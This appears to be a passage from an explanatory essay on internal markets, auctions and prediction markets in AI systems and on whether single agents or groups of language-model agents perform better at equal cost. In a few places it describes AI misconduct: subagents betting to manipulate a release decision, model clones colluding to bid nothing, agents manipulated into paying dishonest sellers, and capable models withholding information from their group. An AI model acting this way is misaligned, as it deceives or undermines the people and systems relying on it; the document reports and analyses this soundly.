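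### Which groups are likely to merge

Whether a market of agents becomes a single agent depends mainly on whether its members can make binding agreements before they know who will benefit, and on whether they share beliefs about what is likely to happen. They also have to keep giving each member's interests the same weight afterwards. Greater intelligence helps agents find good agreements, but it doesn't ensure that any of these conditions holds.

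The workers in the billing project already share a goal, so they don't need to bargain. If they could also easily share what each has read, the group would come much closer to being a single agent.

Purchasing agents that belong to rival firms, by contrast, have secrets to protect and owners who want different things, and competition law forbids some of the agreements that would make them act as a single agent. Courts can enforce many of their other contracts, but only for events that the contracts describe and a court can verify. Even if each agent were far more capable than a human trader, the market they form could still have no utility function.

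Subagents inside one AI system have no courts to enforce agreements, but training may have the same effect as a contract. If two parts block each other's plans and this lowers the system's score, training can weaken their ability to do so without either part agreeing to anything. Wentworth and Lorell's argument seems strongest in this case, although here it applies only to conflicts that affect the training score.

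An open market also keeps gaining new members, and a contract that Alice and Bob sign today can't bind a trader who arrives next year with different tastes and plenty of peppers. The newcomer would want a say in how the group ranks outcomes, so the old members would have to change the weights or trade with the newcomer as an outsider. Since developers release new AI models every few months, a market of AI agents could keep moving towards a single ranking and never reach one.

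## Markets inside a single AI system

Alice, Bob and the purchasing agents already had their own goals when they entered their markets. A developer can also build a market inside a single system, where the system's parts bet, bid or trade, and gain or lose influence depending on the results. Prices could then combine what the different parts know, as they do in an economy. Researchers have designed such markets both for forming beliefs and for choosing actions.

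### Bets that update beliefs

Suppose two parts of the billing system estimate the probability that tonight's test will fail, one at 0.8 and the other at 0.4. Each has $60 and splits it between failure and success in proportion to its estimated probabilities, so the first bets $48 on failure and $12 on success, while the second bets $24 on failure and $36 on success. Of the $120 total, $72 is on failure. A bet that pays $1 if the test fails therefore costs 60 cents, and the system's overall estimate of the probability of failure is 0.6.

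If the test fails, the two divide the pool in proportion to what they staked on failure. The first gets $80 and the second gets $40, so their shares of the wealth change from one-half each to two-thirds and one-third. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives the same numbers. Someone who thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right would start with a probability of one-half for each, multiply it by the probability that forecaster gave to failure, and rescale the results (0.4 and 0.2) to add up to 1. If both make the same forecasts tomorrow, the price will be about 0.67.

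Bettors who follow the Kelly rule bet to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) prove that with any number of such bettors, the market price is always the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. They also compare the market's forecasts with those of its best member. Each forecast scores ln(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to what happened, so a lower total is better. Over any sequence of events, the market's total exceeds bettor i's by at most ln(1/wᵢ), where wᵢ is bettor i's initial share of the wealth. A market of 1,000 bettors who start with equal wealth therefore finishes at most about 6.9 behind the best of them, however many events it forecasts.

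In one of their simulations, 100 bettors had fixed, random beliefs about how often an event happens. After it had happened in 10 of 15 trials, the richest bettors were those who put its probability at about two-thirds. No bettor had changed their beliefs, yet the price had moved as if one Bayesian reasoner had watched every trial. The theory assumes that bettors ignore their own effect on the price, which is reasonable in a market of a thousand bettors but not in a market of two.

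### Influence as the stake

The two parts could bet control over future decisions instead of money. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, proved in 2017 that an efficient agreement between people with different beliefs has to work roughly like such a bet. He considered two principals who share one AI system. A policy is efficient if no other policy would give one principal more expected utility without giving the other less, where each principal's expected utility is calculated from their own beliefs. After the system observes h, an efficient policy weights principal i's utility in proportion to wᵢPᵢ(h), where wᵢ is the weight they agreed on at the start and Pᵢ(h) is the probability principal i originally assigned to h.

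For example, Alice and Bob start with equal weights and will have 100 hours of computing time to divide next month. Each gets utility ln x from x hours. Alice thinks demand for their product will rise with probability 0.8, and Bob thinks 0.4. They could agree to take 50 hours each whatever happens. The efficient policy gives Alice about 67 hours if demand rises and 25 if it doesn't, with the rest going to Bob. By their own beliefs, each then expects about 58 hours, because each gives up hours in the outcome they consider less likely in return for more in the other.

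If the principals have the same beliefs, their weights stay fixed, as in the case Harsanyi described. If their beliefs differ, the system acts like a single agent that is unsure which principal is right and plans to favour whichever one proves right. People who disagree can therefore still own a fairly unified agent, but the agreement gives more influence to those who forecast accurately, whether or not their aims are good. If people staked their influence this way against an AI system that predicts better than they do, they would probably lose most of it, even though the deal looked good to them when they signed.

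### Prices for unproved claims

Bayesian reasoners are supposed to recognize everything that follows from their beliefs, which nobody can do for hard mathematics. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues designed a market called logical induction to address this problem. Roughly speaking, a share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if someone proves the claim. The share's price serves as the claim's probability. The traders are computer programs with limited running time that place orders based on past prices. The algorithm adds more traders over time and limits how much each can lose. Every day, it searches for prices at which the traders' combined orders would make almost no profit, however the open claims turn out.

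If a claim costs 50 cents and its negation costs 40, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and expect to collect a dollar. The trader would get rich if prices allowed this indefinitely, so the algorithm has to move them until they add up to about a dollar. Another trader might notice that claims of a certain form keep turning out to be true and buy them as soon as they appear, which raises their prices long before anyone finds the proofs. If no trader can predict the distant decimal digits of π, the price of a claim that one of them is, say, a 7 settles at about 10 cents, as it does for every other possible digit.

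The central theorem of logical induction is that no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, describe this as a precise form of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that nobody can systematically beat the market. But *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do, and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will take. Logical induction is therefore more useful as a definition of good reasoning than as a design for a working system.

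### Auctions for the right to act

A system usually can't average two plans the way it can average two beliefs, because half of one route and half of another may lead nowhere. Designers of markets for choosing actions have therefore mostly used auctions, in which one part of the system wins control for one step.

John Holland proposed an early version of a market inside a single AI system in 1985. Eric Baum developed the idea into a system called Hayek, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, and described it in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* in 1996. Hayek's agents are simple programs that bid at each step for the right to act. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, makes its move and keeps any reward that results. It then sells the right to act to the next winner.

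Suppose finishing a puzzle earns 10. Agent C can make the last move, so it bids 9 for the chance and pays that to agent B, which made the previous move. B had paid 8 to agent A for its own turn. B and C each earn 1, although B never receives the reward. An agent that wrecks the puzzle might pay 8 and then find that nobody will bid more than 2. After a few such losses, it goes bankrupt and the system removes it.

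Two rules make this work. First, the winner owns the right to act, so no other agent can interfere without buying that right. Second, agents can't create money, which enters the economy only as reward. If they could, two agents could grow rich by undoing each other's moves and paying each other with money they created.

Baum (1999) reported in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* that the Hayek program learned to solve harder block-stacking puzzles than any earlier learning program, though it needed rewards for partial progress to solve them in full generality. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) then started from random computer code in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*. Their economy learned to solve almost all random problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods failed above 8 blocks. They report that it also learned to unscramble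 about half of a Rubik's cube.

Nobody had yet proved that selfish bidding leads to good joint decisions. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a proof for a version in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. This is a Vickrey auction, and it rewards honesty because a bid affects whether an agent wins but not what it pays. If an agent wins at step t, its profit is

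rₜ + γ × (highest bid at step t + 1) − (second-highest bid at step t),

where rₜ is the reward for its move and γ is a number that discounts later income. Chang and colleagues prove that it is an equilibrium for every agent to bid the full long-run value of its move. No agent can then gain by bidding differently, and the auctions choose the same actions as a single agent that maximises the total reward.

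That equilibrium isn't the only one. Suppose one agent's move is worth 1 and another's is worth 2, but they bid 100 and 0. The worse agent wins and pays nothing, and the better one would have to pay 100 to outbid it, so neither has a reason to change. The auction also creates money, because the seller receives the highest bid while the buyer pays only the second-highest. Chang and colleagues fix both problems by giving each agent a clone. Two clones place the same value on the right to act, so at the honest equilibrium the top two bids match and no money is created. An agent that bids 100 for something worth 1 also risks having to pay 100, because its clone may bid the same.

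In the experiments, small neural networks learned how much to bid. One market chose among three ready-made skills to cross two rooms and reach a green goal. When the researchers moved the reward to a blue goal, the market adapted faster than a single network choosing among the same skills, and fewer of its weights changed. In another test, agents learned to rotate and shift distorted images of digits until a separate program could read them, which it did about 93% of the time. These are small problems, and the proof shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that learning will reach it.

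### Hypotheses that pay for their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use an auction to define what it means to choose well with limited computing power. Their agent faces a long series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward for choosing it. No hypothesis can promise more than its wealth, and the one that promises the most wins the auction. The agent follows the winner's recommendation. The winner then pays what it promised and receives the actual reward.

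A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins. If it starts with a wealth of 2, it has 0.8 left after three wins and can then promise at most 0.8. After the fourth win it has 0.5 left, so from then on it can promise no more than its advice is worth.

A good hypothesis could go broke through bad luck, so each one also receives an allowance. For example, hypothesis i might get 1/(n × i²) in round n. The total paid out per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so it always gets another chance.

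Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent boundedly rational if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if it keeps rejecting a hypothesis that promises more than it expects to get, it must have tested that hypothesis and found that the rewards fall further and further short of the promises. They prove that the auction produces such an agent. If one option always guarantees a reward that the hypotheses can work out efficiently, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average. It also learns to bet sensibly on things it can't compute. Given a choice between a sure 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is 1, it learns to take the 0.6, while standard Bayesian theory only requires it to calculate the digit.

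The guarantees apply to the long run, and the agent needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it judges. The theory predicts very little about what happens when two such agents play each other. They can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would gain by cheating whatever the other does, but they can also settle close to any other outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself alone.

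### What has followed with language models

Auction-based learning remained a small field while neural networks became dominant. One practical reason, according to Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, is that a market has to try out huge numbers of simple agents more or less blindly and keep many of them in memory, whereas neural network training usually calculates how each weight should change. They also prove that a market can reproduce any calculation by a standard kind of network, and that in some markets, prices pass backwards through the chain of producers by the same rule that training uses to assign credit. An ordinary network is still not an internal market, because its components share one objective instead of each having its own, as Chang and colleagues note.

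Language models make better traders than random code, because even an untrained population of them can do something useful. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Qu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds Baum's system with language models. All the agents use the same model and differ only in their prompts, which specify when an agent may bid and what it does if it wins. The system sets a new agent's bid slightly above its competitors' so that the agent gets one chance to act, and the bid never changes after that. As in Baum's system, the winner pays the previous winner. Agents also pay rent, and the system replaces those that go bankrupt with altered copies of rich agents or corrected versions of failed ones.

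The researchers limited each agent, for instance to a single tool or to about 128 tokens (pieces of words) of output. They compared the trained market with agents without these limits.

| Task | Market after training | Best unrestricted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% | 51.9% |
| Mathematics, Gemma-2-9B | 45.1% | 44.3% |
| Financial research | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| Open-ended science questions, average | 8.5% | 1.8% |
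| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Before training, the restricted Llama agents scored only 15.9% in mathematics, so the market learned to combine them. The advantage over a single agent is less certain because the 51.9% is the model developer's published score, not a result from the same experiment. Qi and colleagues also report elsewhere a best result of 57.0% and a mean of 43.9% for their standard setting. Removing the auctions worsened the financial results, which suggests that the market rules contributed something beyond the number of agents.

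The market also stops once training ends. During testing, the researchers freeze the bids and switch off all payments, and the system hands control to whichever eligible agent has the highest bid. The market is a way of finding a good set of priorities, and the trained system is closer to one agent following fixed rules.

A buyer needs to see information to know what it is worth, but once they have seen it, they have no reason to pay. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest a way around this problem that language models could use but that would be hard to copy with people. An agent could have another instance read the information and place the bid, and the system could then delete that instance's context.

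### Markets, auctions and votes in one agent

In 2025, Ngo proposed combining several of these mechanisms in his theory of coalitional agency. Subagents would use a prediction market to settle what to believe, because events eventually show which of them were right. They would choose actions by auctioning control, since a complicated plan fails unless one subagent can coordinate all of it. Because bidders have to pay for control, they have no immediate reason to promise more than they expect to deliver.

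Neither mechanism can settle what the agent should value, because no later event shows that one goal was correct. Ngo would have subagents vote on values by random ballot, which picks one voter's favourite with a probability equal to that voter's share of the votes. This encourages compromise. Suppose two subagents have half the votes each, and each values its own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0. If both vote for their favourites, each has an expected value of 0.5. If a third option is worth 0.8 to both, they do better by agreeing to vote for it. The method also gives them a reason to start with extreme demands, so that the other side will concede more in a compromise.

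Ngo suggests we could then treat the market's prices as the whole agent's beliefs and the result of the vote as its goals. He hypothesises that unified agents bargaining over how to make joint decisions would often arrive at something like this, and he takes Critch's theorem as partial support. He describes the work as vague and tentative, and nobody has shown that the three mechanisms would keep subagents honest when combined. One reader objected that a subagent might overbid to mislead the others if that would pay off later. The design also has to keep votes separate from money, because if subagents could buy votes with their winnings, the best forecasters would end up choosing the goals.

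### When a market makes a system more unified

An internal market tends to unify a system's beliefs, because traders can profit from contradictions and poor forecasters lose their money. This can happen quickly. If the events in the first example happen 80% of the time, then after ten nights with eight failures, the bettor who said 0.8 has about 97% of the wealth. After twenty nights with sixteen failures, that bettor has 99.9%, and the market is effectively a single forecaster.

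Wealth stays spread among the parts of a system if they are good at different things. When Qi and colleagues added an agent with every tool to their financial market, its descendants multiplied briefly and then dwindled to a single agent, while the specialists kept growing. Such a system could still have one coherent set of prices, and therefore unified beliefs, even though its knowledge is divided among its parts.

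In Hayek and its successors, selection favours whatever earns money, and all the money comes from one reward, so such an economy can act like a single agent when Alice and Bob's couldn't. But if subagents care about outcomes as well as money, they can use bets to influence what happens. Suppose the billing system will release its software if the market puts the chance of a serious fault below 10%, and most subagents believe the chance is 20%. A subagent that badly wants the release could bet all its money on there being no fault. It would need more than half of all the money to push the price below 10% in the betting pool described earlier, and it would lose everything if a fault appeared. That risk should deter a subagent that values its future influence, but not one that cares only about this release.

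Parts may also have too little reason to contribute. Checking the code for faults takes computing time, but once a part bets on what it finds, the price moves and the other parts can copy it without doing the check themselves. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that a rational bettor facing other rational bettors should, in theory, defer to the price entirely. If every part did that, nobody would bet and the price would contain no information. A designer can reward research directly, but then somebody has to decide which research to reward.

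Chang's auctions rely on clones bidding against each other to keep the price at what the right to act is worth. Suppose two clones each value that right at 6, and no one else wants it. The price is 6 if they compete, but zero if they realise that they reason alike and take turns bidding nothing. The agent whose work created the opportunity may then get nothing for it. Instances of one language model could fairly easily reach such an understanding. The market becomes a worse way to run the whole system as the bidders act more like a single agent.

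### When instructions are cheaper than prices

The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets coordinate people so well. Inside a firm, a worker usually changes departments because a manager says so, without any change in prices. Coase answered that using a market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating a separate contract for each exchange. A firm grows until organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as carrying it out on the market.

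The same comparison applies within an AI system. Suppose the orchestrator of the billing project needs a worker to fix a fault in a file that worker 12 has already read. Worker 12 would need 2,000 tokens to do it, and any other worker would need 30,000. Asking all thousand workers for a bid, at 100 tokens each, would use 100,000 tokens to save 28,000. If the orchestrator keeps a list of which workers have read which files, it can give worker 12 the job directly. If it has only a rough idea, asking the twenty workers most likely to have read the file would use 2,000 tokens and is probably worth it. So an internal market is most useful where nobody yet knows which part is best at what, and instructions need less computation as that knowledge builds up. Qi and colleagues make roughly the same change from prices to instructions when they freeze the bids after training.

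Trading is also less efficient when the traders are bad at it. In 2025, Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where language-model agents act for customers and businesses, and tested it with about 100 customers and 300 businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool showed them the right options, but they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product. Some could also be manipulated into sending their payments to dishonest sellers.

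Those agents had separate owners, and newer models may trade better. But a bias towards the first offer would be especially harmful inside a single system, because money would flow to fast bidders and the system would then give them more control. A developer can prevent this by collecting all the bids before showing them to anyone, which an open market can't easily force its members to do. But every decision then has to wait for the slowest bidder.

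## Whether one agent or several do better at the same cost

Besides collecting bids, agents in a group write messages, read them and sometimes repeat each other's work. A single agent avoids all of this. A group is worth using only if it makes up for the extra work by doing something that one agent with the same resources couldn't.

### Why a 90% gain doesn't settle the question

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports a much-cited result in favour of groups. It describes a tool that searches the web to answer complex questions, in which an orchestrator running Claude Opus 4 planned the research and gave parts of it to other agents running Claude Sonnet 4. On an internal test, this group outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The orchestrator divided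 the task among the other agents and the group found the right answers, while the single agent made slow searches one at a time and failed.

The comparison probably changed both how the system was organised and how many tokens it used. Anthropic found that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a group uses about 3.75 times as many as a single agent. These are averages from Anthropic's data, not counts from the test. Anthropic didn't report how well a single agent would do with 3.75 times as many tokens. It didn't publish the two scores either, so the gain could be a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%.

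Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. But a single agent might not have been able to use the extra tokens equally well. Its context could have filled up, whereas a group has several contexts and can keep working after one agent has run out of room. In that case, dividing the work among agents would matter because it lets the system use more tokens.

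### What counts as the same cost

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that a comparison might hold equal: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and the use of outside tools. A comparison usually can't hold all six equal at once. For example, four agents working in parallel might finish in half the time of one agent but use twice the tokens.

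The paper therefore proposes a one-sided rule. If a single agent does at least as well as a group while using no more of a resource, the group has shown no advantage at that level of use. A better result from the group counts as an advantage only if the single agent had at least as much of the resource available.

A simple way for a single agent to use more computation is to answer the same question several times. The answers can differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a short program can pick the most common answer. If each attempt had an independent 67% chance of being right, a majority of five would be right 79.5% of the time. Real gains are usually smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on questions that are hard for it.

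Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applies this comparison to 14 pairs of models and tests from a 2025 study by Choi, Zhu and Li. A single run had an average accuracy of 0.670, and a debate among five agents averaged 0.715, so debate appears to help. But a vote among five separate answers averaged 0.747. The debate itself began with five separate answers, so the researchers could have stopped there, counted the votes and got a better result for less. (Agents that read each other's answers sometimes abandon correct ones.)

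The debate would also have paid for many more than five attempts. Let K be the number of agents, T the number of rounds, and r the share of one attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. If each agent reads only the others' answers from the previous round, a debate costs as much as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate attempts. KT is the number of times an agent answers. The other term is the cost of reading, because in every round after the first, each of the K agents reads K − 1 answers. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the total is 10 + 10 = 20. For example, if the question and the answer take 500 tokens each, the ten answers cost 10,000 tokens, and reading four answers each costs the five agents another 10,000. A fair opponent for this debate would be a vote of 20. Ten agents would cost as much as 65 attempts, so doubling the group more than triples the cost.

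The formula treats all tokens alike, which can overstate the cost of a group. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, the five-agent debate costs only about as much as 13 attempts.

Separate contexts can also save computation. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that a model doing five independent subtasks in one context must keep its stored results from the first four while it works on the fifth. If each subtask takes 20,000 tokens, the model must relate about 5 billion pairs of earlier and later tokens. Splitting the same tokens evenly across five contexts reduces the total to about 1 billion pairs.

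The number of tokens a group uses also depends on its size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested groups of 1 to 32 agents on building web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, but the total kept rising as the group grew. For example, eight agents using 50,000 tokens each would use twice as many in total as one agent using 200,000. This result therefore doesn't make eight the best size unless larger groups also build better software.

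### Why messages can lose information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context available to a single agent, and M the messages that a group makes from C. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. A theorem called the data processing inequality then implies that

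I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Messages M made from a context C can't carry more information about the answer than C does. An agent that has C could write the same messages and then do whatever the group would have done with them, so the best possible use of C is at least as good as the best possible use of M.

Suppose worker 12 in the billing project reads a long error log and tells the orchestrator that payments fail at weekends. The log also shows a failure on a public holiday, which suggests that payments really fail because the bank is closed. An agent with the whole log in its context can still notice this later, but the orchestrator can't work it out from worker 12's message.

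The theorem is about the best possible use of a context, but real models often use long contexts badly. They may overlook a fact in the middle or confuse two similar passages. Suppose a question depends on four facts and a single agent has an 80% chance of finding each one. It finds all four 41% of the time. Four agents that each read a quarter of the text might find their fact 95% of the time. If each message then has a 97% chance of preserving its fact, all four facts reach the orchestrator 72% of the time. The group does better than the single agent as long as each message's chance of preserving its fact is above about 84%. The inequality still holds because the text contains every fact in the messages, but the messages can include facts that the single agent missed.

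The theorem also does not account for the effort of working out what the evidence implies. The number 8,633 already determines its prime factors, so a message containing "89 × 97" adds no information, but it saves the reader the work of finding them. Extra computation can likewise help a model that already has all the evidence. That computation can be used to run a group of agents or to let one agent think for longer, and only experiments can show which works better.

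### Tests with equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela ran such experiments with four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each question required finding several facts in sequence, such as a film's director, then the director's birthplace, then that town's population. A single agent and a whole group had the same limit on total thinking tokens, and the agents in a group shared that limit.

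They tested five kinds of group. In the sequential design, a planner divides the question into steps, workers complete them in turn, and another agent combines the results. In the debate design, two agents answer separately and criticise each other's answers before a third agent decides. The roles design has two solvers, along with an agent that extracts facts and a sceptic. The table gives average accuracy across the four models and two sets of questions.

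| Thinking limit | Single agent | Sequential | Debate | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.370 | 0.363 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.380 | 0.365 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.388 | 0.381 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.403 | 0.398 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.420 | 0.417 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.420 | 0.423 |

The groups did better with a limit of 100 tokens, but that is too few for useful reasoning. The single agent did best at every higher limit, although debate and roles almost matched it by 10,000 tokens. The single agent also usually used less of its allowance than the groups did, so its advantage was larger than the table suggests when actual token use is counted.

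The single agent and the sequential group often failed on different questions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1,175 questions with a limit of 1,000 tokens, both were right on 265, only the single agent on 124 and only the group on 72. On those 72, the group had considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. But considering more possibilities also led to mistakes. On 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the group came across the right answer while thinking and then gave a different one. Someone who always knew which system to trust would score 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent, so using both could be worthwhile if there were a reliable way to check the answers.

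Tran and Kiela also tested whether groups do better when the context is harder to use, by damaging the text that Qwen3 received. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was ahead, but at 70% the sequential group was clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. Of these tests, adding irrelevant sentences is probably the closest to what happens in a long search, so the experiment gives only limited support to the idea that groups cope better with cluttered contexts.

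### Results for different kinds of work

Tran and Kiela's systems only answered questions from text. Kim and colleagues tested agents that use tools over many steps. They combined nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five architectures (a single agent and four kinds of group) on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. The last two columns below show the relative difference between each group's success rate and the single agent's.

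| Kind of work | Single agent's success rate | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
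| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

In financial analysis, the centralised group raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. The orchestrator instead had separate agents research the recipe, check the inventory and do the crafting. Only the crafting needed an agent, and messages between the agents used up much of the budget. Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a group was −0.3%, but the effect varied widely between tasks.

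The independent groups did worst on five of the six benchmarks. Their agents never communicated, and the software joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. So the poor results aren't evidence against voting, which also uses separate attempts but can discard mistakes.

The paper describes matching both total iterations and total tokens, but it also reports that groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent, so it is unclear how equal the budgets were. If the groups did use more tokens, their worse results in Minecraft are strong evidence against using groups there. Their better results in finance are less conclusive, because a single agent with the same budget might have achieved part of the improvement.

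Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents are unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less room for improvement but the coordination overhead remains. This rule correctly predicted the effect of using a group in 94% of cases on the software and command-line benchmarks. But each configuration there had only 20 tasks, so a single agent could cross the threshold by luck, which would also make the group look worse by comparison. The table also contains exceptions. The best group outperformed a single agent that completed 62.9% of office tasks, and the centralised group did worse than a single agent that completed only 34.4% of command-line tasks. Kim, Gu and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle in the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*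 (2026).

Their best-known figures are for error amplification, which was 17.2 times in independent groups and 4.4 times in centralised ones, where an orchestrator checks the workers' results. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures create, based on the tokens in the agents' records. They don't mean that independent groups fail 17 times as many tasks, which would be impossible because a single agent already fails about half. Groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. Central checking still seems useful, but it affects the final result much less than the best-known figures suggest.

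Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict success rates. It explained 37.3% of the variation among configurations held back from the fitting, while a much simpler model, based on the AI model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36.0%. The extra measurements of messages, overhead and errors therefore added very little. The full model was better at choosing between architectures, picking the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. But it predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark it hadn't been fitted to, so it may be a poor guide to new kinds of work.

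### When agents have different evidence

What each agent knows at the start affects whether messages between them can help. If every agent receives the same prompt, messages can't add evidence, so the natural comparison is a vote among separate attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared debate with voting on 250 exam questions, using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Five copies that debated for three rounds scored 56.7%. A vote among 16 separate attempts scored 58.1% with 29% fewer tokens, though the difference in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

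If each agent has different evidence, voting is sometimes no better than guessing. Suppose three agents each see a different coin toss and have to say whether the total number of heads is odd. One coin gives no clue, so each agent can only guess, and a vote is right half the time however often they repeat it. If they tell each other what they see, they can always get it right.

Agents still have to share the right facts and use them. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, five agents solved 200 puzzles with four options each. Every agent saw the same four facts, which favoured a wrong option. Each also saw two of six other facts, which favoured the right option.

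| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Guessing at random | 25.0% |
| Debate with messages from other puzzles | 24.8% |
| Debate with real messages | 18.2% |
| Vote of 5 | 7.7% |
| Vote of 30 | 1.0% |

Adding votes made the results worse because most agents chose the option that the shared facts favoured, so that option won more reliably. Debate did better than voting but worse than guessing. The agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of puzzles. The single agent with all the evidence used 777 tokens, while the debate used 23,604. A more capable model would probably share facts better, but there would still have to be a good reason to divide the evidence.

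Sometimes no single agent can see all the evidence, because it is private or too large for any agent's context. The group must then be compared with an agent that sees only part of the evidence, and communication can help much more than when one agent sees everything.

### Which jobs suit a group

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine published studies, including those by Tran and Kiela and by Kim and colleagues, with 516 multi-agent configurations in total. Groups beat one run of a single agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make repeated attempts. On average, groups scored 5.1 percentage points lower than single agents allowed repeated attempts and 1.2 points lower than single agents with a matched budget.

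These averages can't show how often groups help in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and one study supplied more than a third of the configurations. But they illustrate how much a result can depend on the comparison. One method beat the baselines by 8.9 points in its original paper but scored 2.4 points below the baselines in a later audit. Trying many designs and reporting the best can also produce a false success. In a simulation of 20 designs, none with a real advantage, it did so 24.6% of the time.

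The results are fairly consistent within each kind of work. When all the evidence fits in one prompt, a single agent or a vote is usually the best use of a budget. When each step depends on the last, as in the Minecraft tasks, dividing the work mostly adds messages. Groups are most likely to do better when a job splits into largely independent parts, especially if the material would not fit in a single context. Anthropic's board-member question and much of the financial analysis were of this kind. In Kim and colleagues' web research test, though, the best group gained only 9.2%. The models and questions were different, but this suggests that much of Anthropic's 90.2% gain came from a larger budget or from a test that suited groups unusually well.

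Repeated attempts help a single agent more when there is a good way to check its answers. If one attempt at a program has a 30% chance of working and automatic tests catch every failure, five independent attempts produce at least one working program 83% of the time. A group of agents can use such tests too, so in a fair comparison both the single agent and the group should have them.

### Newer models and agents trained together

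Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Kim and colleagues checked their predictions on frontier models they hadn't used for fitting, but only in web research, where those for groups were off by an average of 6.1 percentage points. Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with a sequential group on several versions of Gemini, without a thinking limit. From Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, both improved with each more capable model, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead.

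More capable models don't automatically cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that groups of OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible group result, while groups of the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Both had instructions to maximise the group's revenue, but several of the more capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing improved their cooperation. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also describes two models, working as coding agents, that did worse together than one did alone.

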